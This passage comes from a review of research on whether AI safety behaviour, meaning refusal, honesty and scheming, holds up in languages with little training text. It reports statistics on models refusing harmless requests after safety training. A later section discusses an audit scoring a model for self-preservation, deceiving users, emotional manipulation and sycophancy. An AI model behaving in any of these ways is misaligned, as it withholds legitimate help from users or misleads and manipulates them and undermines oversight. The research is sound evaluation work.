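| Pretraining text | Safety examples | Only text matters | Only examples matter | Each needs the other |
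|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Few | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Little | Many | 40 | 90 | 55 |
| Much | Few | 90 | 40 | 55 |
| Much | Many | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Yoruba belongs in the top row and English in the bottom one. All three assumptions give the same rates in both of those rows and differ only in the middle ones. Researchers can create the case of little text and many examples fairly easily by adding safety examples in a language with little text to a finished model's training.

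The three views predict different effects from adding safety examples. On the first view, refusal needs direct feedback, so new examples should help mainly in the language they are written in. On the second, examples in a few languages should help in every language the model understands. On the third, the number of safety examples is one of the confounders. If it is the main one, adding examples should flatten the gradient even though the amount of pretraining text stays the same. Shen and colleagues' explanation of their Llama 2 results implies that adding examples would help little.

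Llama 2 had hardly any gap between languages before its safety training. *Aya Model* (2024) reports the same for another model without refusal training, whose rate of harmful answers was 89–90% across languages.

### Safety examples in 44 languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) added safety examples in dozens of languages at once. They replaced the harmful phrases in English requests with labelled blanks and had a language model translate the rest. Filling the blanks in each language with harmful or harmless phrases produced requests with nearly the same wording, so a model could learn not to refuse a harmless request just because it was worded like a harmful one.

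The training data covers 44 languages, and the researchers tested the models in 60. They started with the finished versions of three open models (Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B). They first trained each model to imitate refusals and helpful answers, then used preference training on pairs of the model's own answers. The table shows the results after both stages for the 43 trained languages other than English and the 16 untrained ones. The averages for harmless requests are calculated from the study's rates for each language.

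| Model | Languages | Harmful answers (%), before → after | Harmless requests refused (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Trained | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.4 → 6.5 |
| | Untrained | 11.0 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained | 16.0 → 2.0 | 4.6 → 4.8 |
| | Untrained | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained | 24.3 → 2.8 | 2.6 → 22.1 |
| | Untrained | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 14.1 |

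Harmful answers became almost as rare in the untrained languages as in the trained ones, which the second view predicts. But many of the untrained languages are closely related to trained ones. For example, Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is very similar to Portuguese.

Hausa and Zulu are a harder test because they have no such close relatives in the training data. They account for most of the remaining difference in Apertus, whose average in the untrained languages would be 1.4% without them. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after training for these two languages and for three African languages that were in the training data.

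| Language | In the training data | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 20.3 → 1.0 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 15.7 → 2.6 |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 5.8 → 23.1 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 19.4 → 6.0 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 16.7 → 3.2 |

In Apertus, training cut harmful answers by at least 90% in the three trained languages, but only by 38% in Hausa and 22% in Zulu. Examples in a language seem to matter more when the model knows it poorly, which is closer to the first view. The contrast is weaker in the other two models, and five languages are too few to settle the question.

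Olmo's harmful answers in Amharic quadrupled after the training, perhaps because the model had mostly written nonsense in Amharic until then and learned to answer before it learned to refuse.

Some of the gains also came from the models refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. After training, Apertus refused 27.3% of harmless requests in Yoruba, up from zero, and Olmo refused 45.1% in Swahili, up from 0.3%. Most of the increase came from imitation, which raised Olmo's average from 2.7% to 28.4% before preference training lowered it to 19.8%. In the preference data for Apertus, 91% of the pairs taught the model to answer harmless requests. These refusal rates may be too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The training also lowered Llama's score on a test of school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5%.

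### Learning from the model's own English answers

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, closed much of the gap without giving the model any new refusals to imitate. They used two copies of the same model. The first answered a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The second received the same request, its English original, and an instruction to reason in English and reply in Bengali. They then trained the first copy to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the second, which stayed fixed.

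The method gives some tokens more weight than others:

weight = certainty of the fixed copy × (1 − probability the trained copy gives to the fixed copy's top choice)

If the fixed copy's certainty is 0.9 and the trained copy gives the fixed copy's top token a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.81. If the trained copy gives that token a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the two copies' predictions differ, such as the opening words of a refusal.

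Without any further training, Llama 3 8B failed on 21.2% of harmful requests across ten languages, but on only 3.8% when it was also given the English original and the instruction, as the fixed copy is. It could evidently already write refusals in most of these languages, but the requests were not connected strongly enough to its English safety training. This supports Pope's account of where the problem lies.

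Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in those languages and six others. The next table gives failure rates in percent on the same 315 requests in each language, before and after training.

| Resource level | Languages | Trained | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | English, Chinese | Yes | 6.7 → 0.8 | 10.0 → 0.6 |
| High | Italian, Vietnamese | No | 18.1 → 1.4 | 12.2 → 1.4 |
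| Medium | Arabic | Yes | 11.4 → 1.3 | 12.7 → 3.8 |
| Medium | Korean, Thai | No | 14.1 → 1.6 | 11.4 → 2.1 |
| Low | Bengali | Yes | 14.0 → 2.2 | 22.2 → 3.8 |
| Low | Swahili, Javanese | No | 54.4 → 4.6 | 57.3 → 42.2 |

With self-distillation, Llama's untrained languages improved about as much as the trained ones, including Swahili and Javanese. Ordinary preference training on the same four languages did far worse. It lowered the failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 53.3%, whereas self-distillation lowered it to 4.1%. So when safety training fails in a language, as Shen and colleagues' did in Kamba, the cause may be the method rather than a lack of pretraining text.

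Qwen3 still failed on 67.6% of requests in Swahili, but the study counts nonsense as a failure, and 61.0% of the answers were nonsense while 6.7% were unsafe. In one published example, the trained model recognized in its English reasoning that the request was harmful, then wrote a meaningless reply in Swahili. Its Swahili exam score was higher than Llama's (42.7% against 36.4%), so a model can read a language fairly well and still be unable to write a refusal in it. More pretraining text would probably help with the writing.

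Llama's exam scores hardly changed, which shows that the training did not damage its general knowledge. But multiple-choice exams don't measure whether a model has become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### How far English examples go

Neither experiment shows what the same training would achieve with English examples alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this in 12 European languages. They started with two sizes of Llama 3.1 whose refusal mechanism other developers had disabled, then trained them on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. English-only training used 2,889 pairs, and balanced training used that many in each of the 12 languages. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful, averaged over six languages that the researchers call low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

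| Model | Refusal disabled | After English-only training | After balanced training | Meta's original version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough, and the larger model's results support this: after that training, 19.8% of its answers in Slovenian were still harmful. But in the smaller model, English-only training worked better than balanced training while using a twelfth as many examples. In both models, English-only training removed more than 85% of the harmful answers in these languages, so most of the effect carried over from English.

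Two features of the experiment make that transfer look easier than it may be elsewhere. The models had already been through Meta's safety training, so the English examples may have restored a mechanism that once worked in several languages. Text in the languages tested is also not very scarce. Polish, for example, accounts for about 2% of web pages, over 200 times the share of Khmer.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Training on English examples led to the lowest rates of harmful answers across the languages, while training on Latvian or Lithuanian examples led to the highest. A model seems to learn more from a safety example in a language it knows well, which suggests that the effects of pretraining text and safety training interact. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to write more safety examples in English than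 to translate all the existing ones into Latvian.

Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on this European data. It gave no harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, none of which was in the data, while the original model gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time in these languages. But training that rewards only refusal could easily make a model refuse harmless requests too, so the result would be remarkable only if the model still answered those as before.

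### Do reward models fail in low-resource languages?

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that training after pretraining can't close the gap, mainly because the accuracy of reward models is near chance in low-resource languages.

Such a reward model would spoil preference training. Suppose that each comparison moves the chatbot one step toward the answer that the reward model scores higher. If the reward model is right with probability p, the average movement toward the better answer is

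p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

steps per comparison. Shen and colleagues measured a p of 0.633 in high-resource languages, which gives a net movement of 266 steps over 1,000 comparisons. Their 0.494 in low-resource languages gives −12, slightly in the wrong direction. A real reward model can do more damage than a coin toss with the same accuracy, because its mistakes follow a pattern. If it tends to prefer long answers, for instance, training will steadily make the chatbot's answers longer, whether or not they are safe.

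Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues' experiment and needs replication, but they write that it holds "regardless of model scale", which an experiment with a single small model can't show. They also cite *M-RewardBench* (2024), which tested many reward models in 23 languages. It found that the models were significantly worse outside English, and better in languages with more resources and better translations. This is evidence of a gradient in accuracy, which is a weaker claim than that accuracy is at chance.

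Even if reward models failed completely in these languages, developers could train without them. Most of the improvement that Neuwinger and colleagues found came from imitation, which uses no reward model. On average across the 60 languages, imitation alone cut harmful answers from 10.3% to 3.0% in Apertus, from 15.9% to 1.7% in Llama and from 21.5% to 4.3% in Olmo.

The Aya project's researchers reduced harm by 78–89% with a technique called safety context distillation, which they applied after pretraining. Lucas and colleagues cite these reductions and recommend building safety into pretraining, but the reductions are better evidence that later training can work.

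Lucas and colleagues also report an experiment with English dialects, which avoids problems of translation and script. They tested 20 classifiers that flag harmful content. Without extra training, accuracy was 82.8% in Standard American English and averaged 67.1% across 50 dialects. Training on examples in the dialects shrank this gap from 15.7 points to at most 0.2. In six dialects, the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 points more often, which the researchers interpret as proof of a pretraining bottleneck. The reduction in the accuracy gap is more striking than this remaining difference, although flagging harmful text is easier than also having to reply to it, as a chatbot must.

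### The gap in current models

Developers publish little about how safe their models are in different languages. A 2025 survey covered 24 leading models with system reports and found that only 5 of the reports described any multilingual safety work. Academic research is also limited. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies, and only 18 of them meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

Independent tests are more informative, at least for open models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested several of these models on 200 harmful English requests and on variants translated into 59 other languages.

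| Model | Harmful answers, English (%) | Harmful answers, translated (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

The average gap has practically disappeared in Qwen3.5 and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, though GPT-OSS refuses almost a third of harmless requests. Olmo has the largest gap despite a perfect score in English. All these developers had access to much the same web, where text in Yoruba or Khmer is scarce for everyone, so differences this large probably owe a lot to how they trained their models. (They may also have filtered and repeated the scarce text differently, which the test can't rule out.)

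Extra safety data does not always help. The 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a project in which researchers trained open multilingual models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. The models generally became harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but when the researchers left ambiguous refusals in the data, attempts to trick the models succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often. The review also reports that MPO, a method that aims to make a model prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in English, consistently beats standard preference training. However, in Neuwinger and colleagues' test, a public Llama model trained with MPO gave harmful answers to 5.1% of requests in low-resource languages, slightly more than the original model's 4.3%.

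### How much of the gap safety examples can close

Before Neuwinger and colleagues trained their models, the rate of harmful answers averaged over all 60 languages was higher than the English rate by 4.8 percentage points in Apertus, 6.0 in Llama and 20.2 in Olmo. Afterward the gaps were 0.5, 1.8 and 2.6 points, so by a rough estimate, training closed 90%, 70% and 87% of the gap.

This took little data compared with pretraining. Apertus was trained on about 409,000 safety examples, roughly half of them harmless requests with helpful answers. Llama and Olmo were trained on a sample of only about 72,000, or 1,600 per language. If each example had 500 tokens, that would be 0.8 million tokens per language, about a thousandth of the Swahili text in MADLAD-400.

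These percentages somewhat overstate how much training narrowed the gap, because any difference in points shrinks as all the rates approach zero. Llama's average rate was 1.6 times its English rate before training and ten times afterward (2.0% against 0.2%). A gap between English and the average language also doesn't necessarily mean that safety increases with the amount of text in a language. Before training, Llama was less safe in Korean and Turkish than in Swahili and Yoruba, which have far less text. On a separate test that grouped languages by resource level, training reduced Llama's difference between high- and low-resource languages by a little more than half, from 2.9 points to 1.3.

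Modest amounts of safety data can probably remove well over half of the gap in languages a model already writes competently, even if few of the examples are in those languages. This is evidence against the strong form of the pretraining explanation. Results are much less predictable in languages the model barely knows, ranging from Apertus's large gains in Amharic to Olmo's losses in the same language. Some of the apparent safety in these languages is just a greater tendency to refuse.

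## Does it matter what the text is about, and how tests are translated and scored?

All these comparisons measure exposure to a language by the amount of text. But web text in a language with little data also differs in content from English web text. Some of it is scripture or machine translation, and some is not in the language at all, so a model could read the same number of words in two languages and learn less about danger from one of them. The measured responses may not be comparable either, because researchers mostly use software to translate the harmful requests and judge the answers, and its mistakes may vary by language.

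### What web collections contain

For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had 51 volunteers label up to 100 lines from each of 205 language collections in five public datasets. The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 of the collections. In mC4, a dataset of web pages, the average collection had 72% correct lines, 16% in the wrong language and 11% that were not language at all. Weighting the collections by size raises the correct share to 93% and lowers the wrong-language share to 2%, so the smaller collections had higher error rates. These figures are rough because the audit focused on the smallest collections and some volunteers used dictionaries to label languages they did not speak.

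Collections of text in small languages pick up many mislabeled pages because other languages have so many more pages. If a program mislabels 0.01% of a billion pages in a large language as a smaller related language, it adds 100,000 wrong pages to the smaller language's collection. If that collection had 10,000 genuine pages, 91% of it would now be in the wrong language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a public collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, reports that such contamination sometimes exceeds 90%. In about a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the words typical of the language, and the developers filtered these documents out.

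Wrong pages make a language appear to have more text than it does. Correcting for them would lower the estimated amount of text for scarce languages and make the fall in refusal more gradual. The correction is usually small. At the steepest rate in Aziz and colleagues' results, about 20 points of refusal per tenfold reduction in text, a collection with 72% correct lines would be off by only 3 points, while one with 90% wrong pages would be off by 20.

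Much of the genuine text is religious. In about 70% of *FineWeb2*'s 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or, less often, from Wikipedia and its sister sites. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages and noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 and Jehovah's Witness text in 37.

Most of these languages have far less text than the ones tested in refusal studies. Only 474 of the language-script pairs in *FineWeb2* have more than 1,000 documents, whereas Khmer has 1.6 million and Amharic about 430,000. A Bible has fewer than a million words, so one copy would make up about 0.1% of the 667 million Khmer words and 0.3% of the 240 million Amharic words. Other religious writing would add to this, but scripture alone can't be most of a model's training text in either language.

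Machine translation is probably the bigger concern for these languages. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched sentences with their translations across 90 languages, using web pages from 2017 to 2020. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages had worse translations than those in only two, which suggests that machines had translated them.

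These widely translated sentences also covered a different mix of topics. Linguists classified 10,000 English sentences and put 22.5% of those with a single translation under conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those in eight or more languages. The share of news fell from 12.2% to 9.5%, and that of law and government from 7.2% to 4.8%. Many of the opinion sentences came from shallow English articles, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, apparently translated in bulk to earn advertising revenue. The researchers conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in languages with less text, although they could calculate the translated share only for the 54 largest languages.

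### Why a billion words can be two different doses

A model could learn grammar and common vocabulary from a billion words of either scripture or news and forum posts. But only the news and forums would show it how most modern harmful requests are worded, in contexts that make the danger clear. News reports describe frauds, poisonings and cyberattacks, and who suffered from them. On forums, people ask for help, and others sometimes object to what they ask. Scripture contains many passages about killing, theft and lying, and many outright prohibitions, but nothing about malware or credit cards.

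Suppose that 2% of news and forum text concerns such dangers, but only 0.1% of religious text does. Two languages each have a billion words of text. In the first, 80% of the text is news and forums and 20% is religious, so 16.2 million words concern these dangers. In the second, the shares are reversed, and only 4.8 million words do. Both languages have the same amount of text for learning grammar, but the second has less than a third as much for learning what is harmful. If the religious share grows as text becomes scarcer, refusal would fall faster than general ability, as the first view predicts, but the cause would be the content of the text.

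This is a conjecture, since nobody seems to have measured how the content of a language's text affects refusal in it. Narrow text might also make a model less dangerous. A model trained on no Yoruba text about malware will struggle to help with malware in Yoruba. The Bible and mass-produced translations repeat the same sentences in many languages, which might help a model connect a language that has little text with English. If safety spreads between languages through shared concepts, such text could improve safety more per word than original writing.

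Developers also change the content of text when they clean it. Kudugunta and colleagues removed pornographic pages from their Chinese text, which shrank it by 56%. When they tried lists of toxic words on their collection of translated sentences, the lists flagged more than 3% of the documents in 40 languages. In most of those languages, the flagged words only looked like toxic ones, and some lists included words for "mercy" and "purity". Filters like these could remove descriptions of harm from some languages much more than from others.

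### Text about AI

Most writing about how AI systems behave, or should behave, is probably in English. If a model's behavior depends partly on how its training text describes AI systems, the model might have learned a clearer picture of a careful assistant in English than in Khmer.

Two experiments tested whether text about AI influences behavior, though neither varied the language. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of this text. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving AIs raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

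In the experiment mentioned under the second view, OpenAI tested the same idea on a model about the size of its o4-mini, adding the documents between pretraining and later training. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose an aligned action, another on the same number about AIs that chose a misaligned one, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, coding and other questions, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the first copy was the most aligned and the second the least, as expected, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.

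The order did not hold in more realistic tests. In chats, both copies trained on documents about AI did at least as well as the copy that was not, and the copy trained on misaligned examples did best on a test of concern for human well-being. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model.

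Given these results, a lack of text about AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the refusal gap. The documents contained about 340 million tokens, roughly as many words as *FineWeb2* has in Amharic altogether, and still had no consistent effect on realistic behavior. But the English web probably contains far more writing about AI than that. OpenAI also tested only one model with one kind of fictional scenario, and did not focus on refusal. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Many English stories and articles describe AIs that deceive people or rebel, so if Tice and colleagues are right, having less of this text in Khmer could make a model safer in that language.

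### What translation does to a harmful request

Most multilingual safety tests use requests translated from English. If a translation turns the name of a poison into the name of a medicine, the model does nothing wrong by answering, but a researcher who counts refusals will record a failure.

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) had a reasoning model propose three sets of translation instructions and tried each with five translating models on 70 items in Thai. They then translated seven English test collections into 11 languages. Some translating models refused to translate certain harmful requests, which would bias a test if researchers silently dropped those items. In other cases, 1.2% of the total, the text passed the automatic format checks but was still in English.

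To check whether translation preserved the requests' meaning, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B label each version as harmful or benign without showing it the others. Of the requests it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign after translation. The next table gives this share for seven languages, and Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the harmful requests from XSTest, one of the collections.

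| Language | Judged benign after translation (%) | Harmful requests refused by Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | | 97.5 |
| Russian | 5.2 | 93.7 |
| Chinese | 5.4 | 91.2 |
| Hindi | 6.2 | 86.4 |
| Polish | 6.5 | 84.4 |
| Turkish | 7.1 | 69.5 |
| Bengali | 8.5 | 80.6 |
| Persian | 8.6 | 84.8 |

In the languages other than Russian, refusal fell by more than translation could explain, even if every changed label meant that a harmful prompt had become harmless. Many of the changed labels were probably Gemma's errors, since its labels matched the original ones on only 88.7% of the prompts even in English. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 points lower on the translations, and that drop is a better rough estimate of how much harm was lost in translation. (Bilingual people were still checking the translations.) The amount of text in each language also explains the differences in refusal poorly, since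 *FineWeb2* has almost seven times as many words in Turkish as in Bengali.

All 11 languages have much more web text than Yoruba or Amharic, which models translate less well. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares three models by chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. For African languages, the best model averaged 46.2 in one direction of translation and 32.0 in the other, compared with 66.2 and 56.9 for languages of western, northern and southern Europe. The researchers attribute Yoruba's low scores partly to known errors in the standard test's reference translations.

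Of the 14 African languages examined more closely, Swahili had the best translations, and those in Amharic and Yoruba were much worse. In Aziz and colleagues' study, all three models' refusals also separated harmful from harmless requests better in Swahili than in Amharic or Yoruba. Poor translations could explain this pattern, but so could the models' weaker grasp of Amharic and Yoruba, since GPT-4o also tended to perform better in languages with more text. Across the 14 languages, the rank correlation between its performance and the amount of text in *FineWeb2* was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation.

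Azime and colleagues warn that safety problems can go unnoticed where tests depend on poor machine translation. They rate 15 African languages as fully ready for safety tests, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging. They base these ratings on web text, translation quality, number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has an AI policy. A "ready" rating does not mean that models are safe in the language, and a national policy is weak evidence that a test would work. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic, Igbo and Zulu are in the top group, so the African languages that appear most often in refusal studies are among the continent's best resourced. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and how alignment generalizes to most of them is unknown.

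### What a literal translation misses

An accurate translation can still be a poor test, because people in Ghana or Kenya may ask for harmful things that no English test includes, or use local expressions for them. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, localizing the requests barely changed the harm signal inside the models. But most of the localized requests were adapted from English ones, and the researchers did not measure refusals, so the result does not show whether models refuse requests about local harms.

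In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Persian. Native speakers checked the translations, and people reviewed the answers. The testers concluded that literal translation was not enough. For example, translated requests that kept English names mixed two languages. The testers also found that refusals differed by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Persian, the models avoided blunt rejections, which would be impolite. In Swahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

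### How well automated judges agree with people

Both habits could mislead an automated judge. Researchers usually check a judge against people with Cohen's kappa, which is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for whether answers were safe. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with people on 3,000 answers to requests in South Asian languages. It reports an average kappa of 0.63 across languages, but its judges had to choose among four labels. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.84 would mean agreement on 92% of answers, and 0.63 would mean about 82%.

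These languages have moderate amounts of text, and there is little evidence about languages with less. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers in a large archive of language research that mentioned automated judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of those 33 relied on a single judge, and according to the survey, judges often overestimate how well models do in low-resource languages.

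A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which Aziz and colleagues used to rescore answers, were trained largely on machine-translated English examples. Both may therefore miss local harms. The paper also cites a study in which models judging text in 28 languages had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias.

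### Which way the errors bend the curve

The same error can have different effects depending on whether researchers count refusals or harmful answers. The table shows how each error would change the results in a scarce language.

| Error | Measured refusals | Measured harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Translation removes the harm | Too few | Too few |
| Request stays in English | Too many | Too few |
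| Judge misses a polite refusal | Too few | Correct or too many |
| Judge counts a warning followed by harmful help as a refusal | Too many | Too few |
| Judge makes random mistakes | Closer to 50% | Closer to 50% |

Lost harm would therefore make the refusal curve too steep, while making scarce languages look safer in studies that count harmful answers. It is probably too rare to explain the main result. If a share b of harmful requests becomes harmless in translation, then

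measured refusal = (1 − b) × harmful refusal + b × harmless refusal

Aziz and colleagues measured a drop in refusal rate from 87.9% to 43.9%. If harmless requests are refused 9.9% of the time, translation would have to make 56% of the requests harmless to cause that drop alone. That seems implausible for Swahili, although nobody has good figures for Amharic or Khmer. Requests left in English matter even less, since they make up 1.2% of the total and could change a refusal rate by about one point at most.

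Random judging errors can't explain the drop either, because they shrink differences. If a judge mislabels 8% of answers in every language, a true gap of 44 points will look like 37. Only errors that mostly go one way could create a gap. The judges' disagreement over Llama's Japanese answers suggests that such errors can be large in a single language. Polite refusals may partly explain that disagreement, but French refusals also tend to be indirect, and the original judge still recorded a high refusal rate in French.

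The choice of requests can reverse the result. Llama's refusal rate in Bengali was 17 points lower than in English on XSTest's harmful requests, but 28 points higher on WildJailbreak's requests, which hide their purpose in elaborate stories. Al Sahili and colleagues suspect that the models follow such stories less well in other languages, since even when the models did not refuse, their answers were less harmful than in English. A researcher who used only these disguised requests could conclude that the model is safer in languages with less text.

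Human review offers some support for the automated results in Swahili. Vij and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B and one other model, and human reviewers rated safety in every language they reviewed, including Swahili, within about 10% to 15% of the English level. The gap was similar in Aziz and colleagues' automated test, where the smaller Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate for harmful requests was 12 points lower in Swahili than in English. But the human reviewers did not cover Khmer, Amharic or Yoruba, where the automated tests found much larger drops.

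## Does the pattern hold for honesty and covert misbehavior?

Refusal is a narrow measure of alignment. A model can decline every dangerous request in a test and still flatter its users, invent facts or conceal what it is doing. A refusal can also be a stock reply that developers train directly, as Neuwinger and colleagues did in 44 languages. If a model refuses in Swahili because it was trained on Swahili refusals, its refusals are weak evidence about how alignment generalizes.

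A model can't be honest just by giving a stock reply, and honesty matters in ordinary conversations as well as dangerous ones. Developers have probably written few examples of it in most languages. On the first view, honesty should therefore weaken well before ability does as text becomes scarce, while on the second view the two should weaken together. Incompetence in a language can make a model look more honest, just as it can make it look safer, because deceiving people takes skill.

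### Scheming scores in six languages

A model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims its developers would reject while appearing to be aligned. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model schemes more in languages with less training text. They used Petri, an open-source auditing program in which one language model, the auditor, sets up a scenario and talks with the model being tested, inventing tools and their results as it goes. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores various behaviors from 1 to 10, where higher scores are worse.

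The researchers tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, in six languages, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. They treated five of the behaviors as an index of scheming. The last row of the table is recalculated from their scores.

| Behavior | English | Chinese | Spanish | Portuguese | Arabic | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.61 | 1.89 | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 2.83 |
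| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 4.40 |
| Self-serving bias | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| Deception toward the user | 2.41 | 2.03 | 2.41 | 2.62 | 2.69 | 2.59 |
| Encouraging delusions | 3.61 | 3.11 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
| Average | 2.08 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.64 | 3.16 |
| Average without self-preservation | 2.35 | 2.32 | 2.44 | 2.66 | 3.05 | 2.86 |

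Truong and colleagues report that scheming scores were 34.2% higher in the languages with less text, averaging about 2.77 in those four languages and 2.07 in English and Chinese. The percentage is somewhat arbitrary because the scale starts at 1. If scores were measured from 1 instead of 0, the same 0.7-point difference would be a 66% increase.

More than half of the difference comes from self-preservation. Without that category, the averages are 2.33 and 2.75, a gap of 18%. Self-preservation scores don't follow the amount of text either, since Arabic scored 1.00, the same as English, while Vietnamese scored 4.40. These figures may come from very few conversations. The researchers averaged only the scenarios that produced a behavior in at least one language, and the self-preservation scores are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be with five scenarios. If there were five, two Vietnamese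 conversations scoring 10 and 9 could produce the 4.40 average even if the other three scored 1.

The researchers report a p-value of 0.019, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance. Their test shuffles all 30 scores in the table as if they were independent, but the five scores within a language share a translator, an auditor and perhaps some of the same conversations. Shuffling whole languages would be safer. English and Chinese have the two lowest averages, with or without self-preservation, which is the most extreme of the 15 ways to pick two languages out of six. Its p-value is therefore 1/15, or 0.067, so six languages are too few for this test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1, ran 1,500 audits per version and still warned that scores for the same type of failure cluster together.

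The bigger problem is that none of the six languages is scarce. Arabic has about 70 times Khmer's share of web pages, and Aziz and colleagues put Spanish in their top tier. Alibaba has not published the mix of languages in the model's training data, so Truong and colleagues estimated it, partly from reports on related models such as one for speech recognition. They could not rank the languages other than English and Chinese by amount of text, so they compared the other four as a group with those two. Alibaba may also have done most of its later training in English and Chinese, which would explain the gap equally well.

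The auditor improvised every conversation, so it may have pushed harder in some languages than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro also translated the scenarios it later judged, although the researchers read ten conversations per language and agreed with its scores. The term "scheming" fits some of the categories only loosely. Encouraging a user's delusions, which had the highest scores, requires no hidden aim. Deceiving the user is closer to scheming, and the gap in that category was 16%, with English and Spanish tied.

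The study supports only the claim that one judge scored one model somewhat worse in four languages with plenty of text than in English and Chinese. That is a good reason to run a larger test, but it is very weak evidence about languages with much less text, such as Khmer or Yoruba.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages, using 4,950 prompts per language on topics from diet to tax evasion. In each prompt, the user states an opinion and invites agreement. The researchers prepared two replies, one that agrees and one that doesn't, and computed how probable the model found each:

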